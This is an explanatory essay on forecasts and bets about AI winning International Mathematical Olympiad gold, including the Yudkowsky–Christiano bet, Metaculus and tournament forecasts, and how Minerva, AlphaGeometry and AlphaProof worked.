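The IMO takes place in July, so a system finished in the last five months of 2025 would satisfy Yudkowsky's wording but not Christiano's. The two versions also differ in the kind of test, since old problems are more likely than new ones to be in the training data. Yudkowsky's version is easier to satisfy, so its probability should be somewhat higher. If the chance of success were spread evenly over four years, about a tenth of it would fall in the last five months, and 16% on Yudkowsky's wording would correspond to a little over 14% on Christiano's.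 The gap would be larger if most of the chance lay near the end, which was likely because the field was improving.

Neither version specified whether a proof in ordinary prose would count. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* had the same ambiguities because its description quoted both wordings. It would resolve yes if either man acknowledged success. A later note listed only the 2023, 2024 and 2025 contests as qualifying, and a July 2024 edit changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025". Christiano eventually told traders on the market's page that he would accept either formal or natural-language proofs.

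### The stakes in bits

Yudkowsky's forecast of "at least 16%" could not be scored, because a log score requires a single probability. Christiano therefore encouraged him to name a higher probability if he wanted more credit for being right. After an email exchange, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%. The difference between their log scores then depends only on whether an AI achieves gold.

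| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | Yudkowsky, log₂(16/8) = 1 bit |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | Christiano, log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits |

Christiano rounded the smaller figure to an eighth of a bit. The stakes are lopsided because both men expected the second outcome, and a forecaster gains little for giving 92% to something his opponent rated at 84%. If Yudkowsky had said 32%, he would have stood to gain 2 bits and lose 0.44.

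Each man could expect to gain by his own estimate. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky's average gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. If it was 8%, Christiano's was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. The bet broke even at a true chance of 11.6%. At these rates, whoever was right would need 20 to 25 similar bets to gain one bit on average, which is why Christiano wanted more bets.

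Matthew Barnett, a forecaster who commented on the original discussion, had wanted a different bet, on an event that Yudkowsky considered more likely than not and Christiano didn't. He suggested asking what rank an AI would reach. Yudkowsky answered that he could hardly find anything five years away to which he would assign 75% and Christiano 25%. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, added that Yudkowsky's beliefs were spread widely over possible futures, so giving a 16% chance to enormous progress did not commit him to a better than even chance of moderate progress.

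Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought gold unlikely, but the result could still favour one forecast over the other. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome, and Yudkowsky's 16% against Christiano's 8% for gold has the same ratio as 66% against 33%. Christiano's small gains from years in which no such event happens also add up. He had earlier considered eight bets on events to which he gave 4% each and Yudkowsky 12%. If none of the eight events happened, the evidence would favour Christiano by a factor of (0.96/0.88)⁸, or about 2. If one happened, it would favour Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6.

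Christiano's post at first proposed that someone who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much weight as Yudkowsky if none did. A commenter calculated that this was like a money bet in which each man started with 1,000 and Christiano risked about 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. Another commenter thought factors of 1.05 and 1.005 would be more sensible, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the proposal to a footnote. He pointed out that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, while readers wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right.

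The later result supports that caution. AI reached gold-medal performance in July 2025, and the best-scoring forecast in this exchange was 30%, from a reader who could give hardly any reasons for it. That forecast scored 1.9 bits better than Christiano's.

### What Christiano would change his mind about

Christiano also said in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2040 from 25% to 40% "or something like that". He might raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a sudden jump to overwhelmingly powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. He would take a gold medal as evidence that engineering effort and social facts, such as who chooses to work on what, limit AI progress more than the steady growth of models does.

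These are large changes. Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he considered gold twice as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2040 as if it does not. The change for hard takeoff multiplies the odds by 2.3.

Such plans also imply something about the case without gold, because a forecaster's possible future beliefs must average out to the present one. With an 8% chance of gold, the absence of gold should have lowered his 25% to x, where

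$$0.08 \times 0.40 + 0.92\,x = 0.25$$

This gives *x* = 23.7%. The same calculation for hard takeoff gives a drop from 30% to 28.3%. He would have changed his views a lot after one gold but very little after four years without one.

Christiano thought a bronze or silver was much more likely than a gold, at perhaps 20%, and did not expect to change his mind if an AI won one. A gold without a solution to the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction as a full success, but by less. He also accepted that a gold would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, and a sign that his own error bars were too narrow.

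The bet left much of the original dispute untested. Christiano called it a "brute test" of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It could not show who was better at extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate. It also revealed little about deep facts of intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. Nor did it bear much on the central claim of *Takeoff Speeds*, that progress is smooth in crowded, profitable areas, because theorem proving was neither.

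That last limit is hard to reconcile with Christiano's plan to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. His theory allowed for jumps in neglected fields, so such a jump should not have counted heavily against it. The systems that reached gold in 2025 came from the crowded area instead, as large companies applied their language models to mathematics. That made the result more relevant to the dispute than Christiano had expected, but a medal cutoff still could not show whether progress had been smooth or sudden.

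## 2021 to 2023: the Metaculus question, a forecasting tournament and early bets

The Metaculus forecast that Yudkowsky doubled most likely came from question 6728, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal in the International Math Olympiad?* (2021). The question opened on 8 March 2021, eight months before his argument with Christiano. It asks for a date and can stay open until 2100, and nearly 300 people have answered it. Unlike a single bet, it shows how opinion changed from year to year, because it ran through the whole period.

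### Question 6728

The question resolves on the date when an AI system does well enough on the most recent IMO exam to earn the equivalent of a gold medal. Developers can still attempt a July exam months later, such as the following March.

The question also requires the system to be open-source. This condition was in force by May 2023, when someone copied the question's terms for a bet but left out the open-source requirement. The question's title may not always have mentioned it. By October 2024 the title included "open-source AI", but the page's address contains only "ai wins imo gold medal", and in July 2025 people still quoted the question as being about "an AI". Anyone who saw only the short version would have taken the date as a forecast for AI in general.

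| Date of forecast | Median | Quartiles | Time left until the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | 2043 | | 22 years |
| July 2022 | 2029 | | 7 years |
| July 2023 | 2028 | | 5 years |
| July 2024 | 2026 | | 2 years |
| October 2024 | July 2026 | March 2025 and October 2028 | 21 months |
| February 2025 | 7 April 2026 | 4 February 2025 and 28 March 2028 | 14 months |
| March 2025 | 2026 | 2025 and 2028 | about a year |
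| 4 July 2025 | 21 June 2026 | | just under a year |

The values for July 2021 to July 2024 come from a post on X by the account JGalt Tweets, written just after the 2025 results. The later values come from archived Metaculus pages. The two sets are consistent in 2024, since the archived October median of July 2026 fits the post's July figure of 2026. The 8% chance of gold by 2025 that came up in Yudkowsky and Christiano's November 2021 discussion provides a rough check on the first value, 2043. A constant yearly chance that adds up to 8% by 2025 puts the median at around 2050, and a chance that rises over time makes it earlier, so 2043 is plausible. The post is the only source for the 2022 and 2023 values.

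The community prediction archived in February 2025 put a quarter of its probability before 4 February 2025. It is more likely that the site was still counting old forecasts that users had never revised than that many users expected a win within days. Few new forecasters joined to correct the old forecasts, as the total rose only from 281 to 284 between October 2024 and February 2025 and was still 284 in March. The median moved by only about a month between October 2024 and July 2025, and inattention may explain that as well as considered judgement does.

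The open-source condition probably pushed the forecast date back too. In December 2024, Metaculus' related question, *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?*, had a median of November 2025, with quartiles of June 2025 and August 2026, from only 15 forecasters. On 4 July 2025 its median was 10 January 2026, more than five months earlier than that of question 6728. This gap only roughly measures the condition's effect, because the related question had its own restrictions. The system had to be a large language model (LLM) and available to the public.

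So even the less strict question had a median date after the 2025 contest. Forecasters were even more pessimistic about the AIMO Prize, which requires a publicly shared model. On Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won?* (2023), they gave 17% to 2025, 32% to 2026, 23.8% to 2027 and 35.8% to 2028 or later. These percentages add up to almost 109%, so they should be read as approximate.

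JGalt's post ends the series with "2025" as the final result. This was the wrong answer to question 6728, because the systems that reached gold-level scores that month were not open-source.

### Minerva

The largest drop in the series, from 2043 to 2029, happened between July 2021 and July 2022. The most obvious possible cause is Google's Minerva, released at the end of June 2022, which almost reached the MATH score that the Hypermind crowd had forecast for June 2025.

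Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built Minerva by further training three sizes of PaLM, Google's general-purpose language model. The training data included 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of technical text, a little over half from scientific preprints and the rest from web pages containing formulas. The researchers cleaned the web pages without breaking up the formulas, so that the model could learn from the equations as well as the surrounding text. They did not train Minerva on MATH, and when testing it they showed it four solved examples followed by a new problem.

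| Parameters | PaLM, before the extra training | Minerva, one attempt | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The last column shows the effect of majority voting. The model attempts each problem many times (64 for the largest version, 256 for the others), and its most common final answer is the one that counts. If 21 of 64 attempts are right and the 43 wrong ones are scattered over many different numbers, no wrong answer comes up 21 times, so the vote returns the right answer even though most attempts fail. This works because a problem typically has many wrong answers and very few right ones.

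The smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM, a model more than 60 times its size, so better training text had improved accuracy more than the extra parameters had. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had held the training text fixed when they extrapolated that 40% accuracy would require 10³⁵ parameters. The middle-sized Minerva passed 40% with about 6 × 10¹⁰ parameters, 24 orders of magnitude fewer.

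Part of the jump also came from the published record being out of date. When Lewkowycz and colleagues ran the same test on OpenAI's latest public model, it scored 19.1%, nearly three times the published record of 6.9%, so a forecaster who relied on that record in the spring of 2022 was using an old number. Minerva had room to improve further. Its largest version was given only 26 billion tokens of the additional training, against 164 billion for the smallest, and Lewkowycz and colleagues described it as highly undertrained.

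All these results were on short-answer questions, and Lewkowycz and colleagues also left proof questions out of their own test set of university problems. A third of Minerva's headline score came from voting, which doesn't help on the IMO because two correct proofs of the same theorem rarely match line by line and so can't be counted as the same answer.

The Minerva paper does include one proof, of a problem from Poland's national school exam that is far easier than any IMO problem. The task was to show that (a² + b²)/2 is greater than ((a + b)/2)² whenever a and b are different. Minerva rearranged the inequality into (a − b)² > 0 and justified this by stating that the square of a real number is positive. The rearrangement is correct, but the square of 0 is 0, so the last step needs the fact that a and b differ, which Minerva left out. A human marker may forgive the omission, but Lean would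 have rejected the step.

### Why the median fell in 2022

Minerva fits the timing only loosely. If the median had already been 2029 in November 2021, a constant yearly chance would have implied roughly a 25–30% probability of gold by 2025, well above the 8% forecast that month. Most of the fourteen-year drop therefore probably came in the eight months between November 2021 and July 2022. Minerva appeared at the very end of that period, so it had a few weeks at most to affect a forecast dated July.

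In the same period, OpenAI announced its Lean prover and DeepMind presented AlphaCode, both in February 2022, and PaLM came out in April. Forecasts about AI in general were also changing. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts from a tournament held later that year, quotes one team's remark that Metaculus' date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had dropped by 15 years in recent months. The team attributed this to models that write text or draw pictures, such as LaMDA, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which had little to do with mathematics.

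If the AGI date fell by 15 years in response to image and chat models, the IMO date could have fallen by 14 without Minerva. New forecasters can also move a median a long way without anybody changing their mind. When one of the AGI dates dropped that year, a forum commenter noticed that about 60 people had joined the question within a few days, increasing the number of forecasters by about a fifth, and suspected that hype had brought them in.

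The best evidence for Minerva's influence comes from individuals such as Rute, who named it as his reason for taking prose systems more seriously. Annual snapshots of the Metaculus crowd forecast are too infrequent to separate Minerva's effect from that of other events in the first half of 2022. Minerva was probably one of multiple influences on the crowd.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

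Participants in a large forecasting tournament gave AI very little chance of winning gold by July 2025, even though they had four months after Minerva's release to take it into account. The Forecasting Research Institute ran this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 80 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

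The tournament had four stages, and participants worked in teams, each of which summarised its discussions in a rationale. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. It hoped to learn whether people who disagreed could persuade one another, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters moved the other side's views much.

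In one of the tournament's 172 questions, participants forecast the year in which an AI would win gold at the olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes for this question and three AI benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts. The last column shows the difference in log score.

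| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 1.2 bits |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 1.8 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Both groups gave each of these outcomes a probability below 50%, and gave gold the lowest. The experts' 8.6% for gold was close to Christiano's 8% from the winter before, while the superforecasters' figure was well below his.

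They were also far below the Metaculus forecast. If Metaculus users thought gold had the same chance each year until it happened, their median of 2029 in July 2022 implied a chance of about 26% by July 2025. They may have put less of the probability in the early years, which would make sense for a steadily improving technology. But a median of 2029 is hard to reconcile with 2.3%, and Metaculus' open-source condition should have made its forecast the lower of the two.

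The experts' lead over the four questions adds up to 6 bits, a factor of 64, but this is much weaker evidence than it would be if the four outcomes were independent. They share a cause, which is that language models improved faster than most people had expected. Anyone who underestimated the models on MMLU was likely to underestimate them on MATH as well. The number of experts may also have been small. According to Hadshar, only nine domain experts gave a date for advanced AI, and five answered a question about AGI. If similar numbers answered the olympiad question, a couple of people with different opinions could have shifted the 8.6% noticeably.

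The experts' advantage disappeared outside AI. Across the 38 questions with known outcomes by mid-2025, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts on green technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, but their optimism made them less accurate. For the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, the experts' median forecast was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. One possible explanation is that specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and in AI that optimism turned out to be justified. Accuracy on the short-range questions was also unrelated to views of the long-range risks, so the 2.3% forecast does not show whether superforecasters also underestimate the dangers of AI.

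The team arguments that Hadshar collected are about more powerful AI, not the olympiad, but they may explain why the numbers were so low. One team described a split between people who extrapolated from the impressive models of the previous year or two and people who took "the long view", citing about 75 years of optimistic predictions about AI that had failed to allow for the difficulties. Several teams reported the opinion that deep learning had fundamental limits that more data and computing power would not remove, and one of them also reported the view that current AI research was a dead end for AGI.

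Forecasters on the other side cited the scaling hypothesis, which holds that existing methods will produce AGI if given enough resources, and the field's record of reaching milestones earlier than predicted. The second argument was the useful one for the olympiad, because forecasts like those for MATH had just badly underestimated progress, and people could see this without knowing what general intelligence requires.

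### Bets made in 2023

By 2023 a few people gave AI a better than even chance of winning gold. One of them, the pseudonymous azsantosk, bet $500 at even odds against Michael Vassar, a former president of the institute that became MIRI. azsantosk (2023) published the terms on 11 May in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The terms followed question 6728, except that a closed-source system would count. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to adjudicate any dispute over the result.

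Mikhail Samin, who writes about AI risk, recalled in July 2025 that he had bet in 2023 on a probability above 70% that an AI would get gold by 2027. He thought prediction markets had been "incredibly underpriced" ever since, but he gave no argument for his number in that post. His forecast may have been no bolder than azsantosk's, although it sounds bolder, because it had longer to come true. If the chance was the same at each of the five contests from 2023 to 2027, 70% over all five is equivalent to 51% over the first three. Both forecasts look good in hindsight, but people have less reason to bring up such bets two years later if they lost them.

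azsantosk did give reasons. In replies to readers, he or she divided reasoning into intuition, meaning the quality of a first guess, and search, meaning how much further thought improves on it. Language models could already learn good intuition from enough good data. Their search was primitive. They wrote out one line of attack from start to finish, and if it failed they threw everything away and started again, without trying easier subproblems first. A better search method could do for mathematics what tree search had done for Go, especially where a program can check the result. Since this was an obvious thing to improve, azsantosk expected somebody to improve it in time.

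The bet was also meant to make people commit to a forecast in advance. azsantosk had noticed that Geoffrey Hinton, a deep learning pioneer, described reasoning as the area where humans were still better, and believed that humans would have no fundamental advantage left once AI could beat them at mathematics. azsantosk thought many people had no definite expectations about AI and so could accept any result without surprise. If they wrote down a forecast, they might notice when it failed.

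Several readers doubted that a gold medal would mean so much. One objected that proving a major theorem takes quite different abilities from winning at the olympiad, and worried about contamination, since a model would probably have seen the problems or very similar ones. This reader estimated a 30–35% chance that an AI not trained on earlier contest problems would win gold by 2026.

Others thought that restriction was absurd, because Question 6728 already required the latest exam and human contestants spend years on old problems. One reader had met gold medallists and expected that most had read dozens of olympiad books. Someone replied that a machine could read every olympiad problem ever published, which no student does, and would then find a couple of problems on any new exam familiar enough to solve without much creativity. That would not be enough for gold, but it would be a start,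 so the objection became a reason to expect gold sooner.

Another doubt was about what kind of system would win. Proof assistants can check proofs automatically, so an AI could practise on its own, as AlphaGo Zero had practised Go, and might become brilliant at mathematics but useless at everything else. Two readers expected something like this, which was a sensible guess in 2023, but the systems that reached gold-level scores in 2025 were language models writing proofs in prose.

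Christiano also joined the discussion, and he now considered an early gold more significant than he had in 2022. He thought IMO problems were easier than research but not very far from it. The main difference, in his view, was that the hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long. He would have been surprised if 1,000 to 10,000 times more computing power and suitable training data could not close the gap between IMO gold and AI that transforms research and development. If an AI won gold in 2023, he would expect transformative AI well before 2030.

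Another reader used the same idea to forecast gold. On a scale where school mathematics is 1, this reader put the IMO at 100 and typical research at 10,000, and rated GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10. The same pattern would put GPT-5 at 100, "which feels uncomfortable to me!" The reader then looked for a reason to doubt this and suggested that models might lack the data to learn the kind of thinking that such long problems need, because people rarely write it down, but admitted that this might be an excuse. When OpenAI announced an experimental model's gold-level score in July 2025, it also said that GPT-5 was coming soon.

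## 2024: how AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof reached a silver-level score

Google DeepMind built its two 2024 olympiad systems around the kind of improved search that azsantosk had bet on. AlphaGeometry, published in January, solved only geometry problems, and AlphaProof wrote Lean proofs for the other areas. In July, AlphaProof and a second version of AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 IMO. They scored 28 points, a silver-level result one point below the gold cutoff.

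### AlphaGeometry: an engine that deduces and a model that guesses

Hard geometry problems usually require the solver to add something to the diagram. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. In triangle ABC, the sides AB and AC are equal, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal too. The proof is easy once the solver marks D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal. D is an auxiliary point, one that appears in the proof but not in the problem. A solver could add infinitely many such points, so it can't try them all.

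AlphaGeometry combines a symbolic engine with a language model. The engine first deduces everything it can from the given facts. If those deductions don't include the goal, the language model proposes one auxiliary point and the engine runs again with that point added to the diagram. This repeats until the proof is complete or the system reaches its limit of 16 rounds.

The engine alternates between two methods. One applies geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, so does this one". The other treats angles, lengths and ratios as unknowns in linear equations and solves them. For example, given a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, it finds that 2b and 2d both equal a + c, so b = d. The engine then applies the geometric rules to this new equality, which may yield more conclusions. It normally runs out of new conclusions within seconds or a few minutes.

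The language model is small, with 151 million parameters, and it learned without human proofs. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts and ran the engine on them. For each conclusion, they traced the deductions backwards to find which points and facts the proof needed. Sometimes the proof used points that the conclusion did not mention. For example, one proof that line HA is perpendicular to line BC relied on points D and E, which are not needed to draw either line. Trinh and colleagues moved such points out of the problem and into the proof, which produced a new theorem with a worked example of an auxiliary construction.

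Running this process for three days on 100,000 processors produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, 9 million of which used auxiliary points. The model trained on all of them, then again on those 9 million. When solving a problem, AlphaGeometry kept the 512 most promising sequences of constructions under consideration at once.

The test consisted of 30 geometry problems from IMOs since 2000. The engine alone solved 14, and hand-written rules for adding points raised this to 18. With the language model, it solved 25. GPT-4, asked to write complete proofs in prose, solved none. The version of Wu's method that Trinh and colleagues ran solved 10 within 48 hours. Wu's method uses the coordinate calculations that Christiano's silver-medallist critic had trusted. On this evidence, the critic was too optimistic about existing programs but right that AI would succeed at geometry first.

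### How close to a gold medallist?

The average gold medallist would have solved 25.9 of the 30 problems. This figure includes partial credit, so a contestant who earned 4 of the 7 points on a problem counts as solving 0.57 of it, while AlphaGeometry scored either 1 or 0 on each problem.

The choice of problems made AlphaGeometry look better than it was, because the 30 were those its specialised language could express. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) later counted 45 IMO geometry problems in total from 2000 to 2024, which they split into 50 for the computer.

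| | The 30 selected problems | All 50 |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | 14 | 14 |
| Average bronze medallist | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Average silver medallist | 22.9 | 33.9 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 | 27 |
| Average gold medallist | 25.9 | 40.9 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | 30 | 42 |

On the selected problems AlphaGeometry was just short of a gold medallist, but on the full set it was level with a bronze medallist.

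Later work also cast doubt on how much the language model had contributed. In April 2024, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) reported that AlphaGeometry and Wu's method between them solved 27 of the 30, so the old algebraic technique solved problems that the new system missed. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) found that adding auxiliary points at random also solved 25, and that a better set of hand-written rules solved 28. A fast symbolic engine and many attempts may therefore have mattered more than a well-trained language model.

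AlphaGeometry solved both geometry problems from the 2000 olympiad and both from 2015, and the coach of the US team recommended full marks for its solutions. That would have given it 14 points in each year, enough for a medal.

### What AlphaGeometry 2 changed

The first AlphaGeometry could not express problems about moving points, questions that ask for the size of an angle, or equations that add several lengths. Chervonyi and colleagues extended the language it used to state problems, which raised its coverage from 66% to 88% of the IMO's geometry problems. Most of the remaining problems involved inequalities, three-dimensional figures or an arbitrary number of points.

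They also rewrote the engine. On 25 problems that the engine could not solve by itself, the average time it took to run out of deductions fell from 1,180 seconds to 3.4. The new engine could also give one point two names, which the old one could not. Suppose lines a and b meet at X and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to define X′ as a point where line a meets the circle and then prove that X′ lies on b. Two different lines cross only once, so X and X′ must be the same point, and X is on the circle.

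The new language models used the architecture of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and were trained on about 300 million synthetic theorems. Half of these theorems needed auxiliary points, compared with 9% before. AlphaGeometry 2 ran several of these models in parallel searches with different settings, some exploring a few lines deeply and others exploring more widely. When a search proved a fact about the original diagram, it added the fact to a shared database for the other searches to use.

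Varying the suggestions helped the models a great deal. Without search, they solved 2 of the 26 problems that needed auxiliary points when they gave only their most likely suggestion, and 9 when they gave 32 varied suggestions per problem. The complete system solved 42 of the 44 problems its language could express.

### AlphaProof: Lean as a game

Plane geometry suits a specialized engine because it has few kinds of object and a fixed stock of rules. For the rest of the olympiad, Google DeepMind used Lean, as the founders of the IMO Grand Challenge had wanted. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as a relative of AlphaZero, the company's program for Go, chess and shogi. In AlphaProof's game, a position is the list of facts and unproved goals that Lean displays partway through a proof. A move is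 a tactic, a line of Lean that changes this list, and AlphaProof wins when no goals remain.

One of their sample moves is `let p := minFac (n! + 1)`, which introduces the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Dividing n! + 1 by any number from 2 to n leaves a remainder of 1, so p must be larger than n, which proves that there is always a bigger prime. Buzzard had used the first step of Euclid's version of this proof as his example of what programs found hard. The move doesn't show that AlphaProof invented anything, because it trained on Lean's library, which contains this proof.

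A neural network with 3 billion parameters reads the position and produces two things, a set of candidate tactics and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will take. A tree search then decides which tactic to explore next. Leaving aside one adjustment to the network's preferences, it picks the tactic with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,\pi\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{n+1}$$

where π is the probability the network gave to the tactic, *n* is how often the search has already tried it, *N* is the number of tries for all tactics from this position, and *c* sets the weight of the second term. *Q* measures how close the tactic seems to bring the proof to its end. If *k* tactics appear to remain, *Q* is γᵏ⁻¹, with γ a constant below 1, so *Q* is 1 when a single tactic is left and shrinks as the estimate grows.

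Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has made 100 tries from some position. It has tried tactic A 80 times, and A has *Q* = 0.6 and π = 0.5, for a total of 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/81 = 0.66. It has tried tactic B only 4 times. B has a lower *Q* of 0.5 and a lower π of 0.1, but its total is 0.5 + 0.1 × 10/5 = 0.70, so the search tries B next. The search therefore mostly picks tactics the network rates highly, but it still returns to those it has rarely tried.

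In a proof, unlike in a board game, one move can create several goals at once. For example, a solver might prove a statement for every whole number by proving it separately for even and odd numbers. AlphaProof gives each case its own branch and concentrates on the one that looks hardest.

### Eighty million practice problems

Unlike a Go program, which can generate endless practice by playing itself, a theorem prover needs statements to prove, and people had written relatively few in Lean. Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Gemini to translate ordinary mathematical text into Lean, starting with about 2,500 problems that experts had formalised by hand. To get more training data, they had the model translate problems that already had a correct Lean version, then used a fast version of AlphaProof to try to prove that the two statements were equivalent. They added the successful translations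 to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples.

The translator got only 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems right on its first try. Its errors mattered less than this suggests, because AlphaProof could still practise on mistranslated problems. For example, if "n² + n is always even" becomes "n² + n + 1 is always even", AlphaProof can practise by disproving the false statement. The translator turned about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem.

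The network trained in three stages. It trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, and then on some 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean's library. In the main stage, reinforcement learning, it attempted to prove or disprove the 80 million statements, and trained only on the steps that worked in attempts Lean accepted. The training program prioritised statements that AlphaProof solved on some attempts but not others, and gave more search time to those it repeatedly failed to prove or disprove.

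The main stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) running for 20 days. Producing the translations took another 100,000 TPU-days. Hubert and colleagues concede that few academic groups could afford this.

### Training again on a single problem

When ordinary search failed to solve a problem, AlphaProof trained further on variations of it. Gemini wrote some variations and built more from the promising ones, until there were hundreds of thousands. Some were simpler cases, some were generalisations, and others were possible intermediate steps. For example, one variation of the 1959 problem about (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) might be to prove the result only for even n. Another might be to prove that any common divisor of the top and bottom also divides their difference, 7n + 1, which is a useful step towards the answer.

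A copy of the network then practised on both the variations and the original problem, learning from every proof that Lean accepted, until it solved the original. Hubert and colleagues call this test-time reinforcement learning. It takes a lot of compute because the system updates its parameters for a single problem, in addition to searching for longer.

They measured the benefit on 258 old IMO problems, which were all the non-geometry ones.

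| Average computation per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days of training on variations | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days of training on variations | 58.3% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computation in the last row as in the first, but solved less than twice as many problems. At the highest setting, it solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

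Hubert and colleagues kept Lean proofs of the test problems out of the training data, but the web text used to pretrain the network may have included discussions of those problems. It could not have included discussions of a new contest's problems. The version of AlphaProof that attempted the 2024 olympiad dated from that July and used a similar method, so the figures above describe it only approximately.

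### The 2024 olympiad

The team stopped the main training and fixed all settings before the IMO released its problems. Lean experts then translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Google DeepMind had agreed in advance with two judges: Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who had won IMO gold as a student, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems. The judges accepted hand translation because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve a problem once it was in Lean. As a side experiment, the team ran its automatic translator, which translated problems 1, 2 and 6 correctly. AlphaProof solved the same three problems, so hand translation probably did not change its score.

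Four of the problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For each of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed 500 candidates, and the right answer was always among them. AlphaProof then tried for up to ten minutes to disprove each candidate. This eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

The figure is probably low because of the form of the question. Problem 1 asks which real numbers have a certain property, and a single counterexample can disprove a wrong answer. Problem 6 asks for the smallest number c that bounds a certain quantity for every function of a certain kind. Disproving the wrong candidate "c = 10" requires proving a smaller bound for all such functions, which is a large part of the problem.

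A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI achieves silver medal standard* noticed that the published Lean statement of problem 6 already contained the answer, 2, and objected that finding the answer is part of the task. The objection would be serious if a person had supplied the 2, but it came from Gemini's list of guesses. Still, it was not much of a discovery, because, as the blog post *AlphaProof and the IMO* notes, 2 is an obvious number to include among hundreds of guesses.

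The judges gave full marks to every solution the systems produced, as Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced on 25 July.

| Problem | Area | System | Time | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 2 | Number theory | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |
| 3 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | unsolved | 0 |
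| 4 | Geometry | AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds | 7 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | AlphaProof | unsolved | 0 |
| 6 | Algebra | AlphaProof | 2–3 days | 7 |

The 19 seconds for problem 4 do not include the time taken to translate it. Only the geometry solution came within the contestants' time limits. Even with extra training on variations of the problem, AlphaProof needed two to three days for problem 1, the easiest on the paper.

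Problem 4 is about a triangle ABC, its inscribed circle with centre I, and two angles that add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on line BI such that AEB is a right angle, which created several pairs of similar triangles. People solved it in other ways. In *IMO 2024 Solution Notes*, for example, Chen (2024) reflects A through I and calls the reflection the most important point to add.

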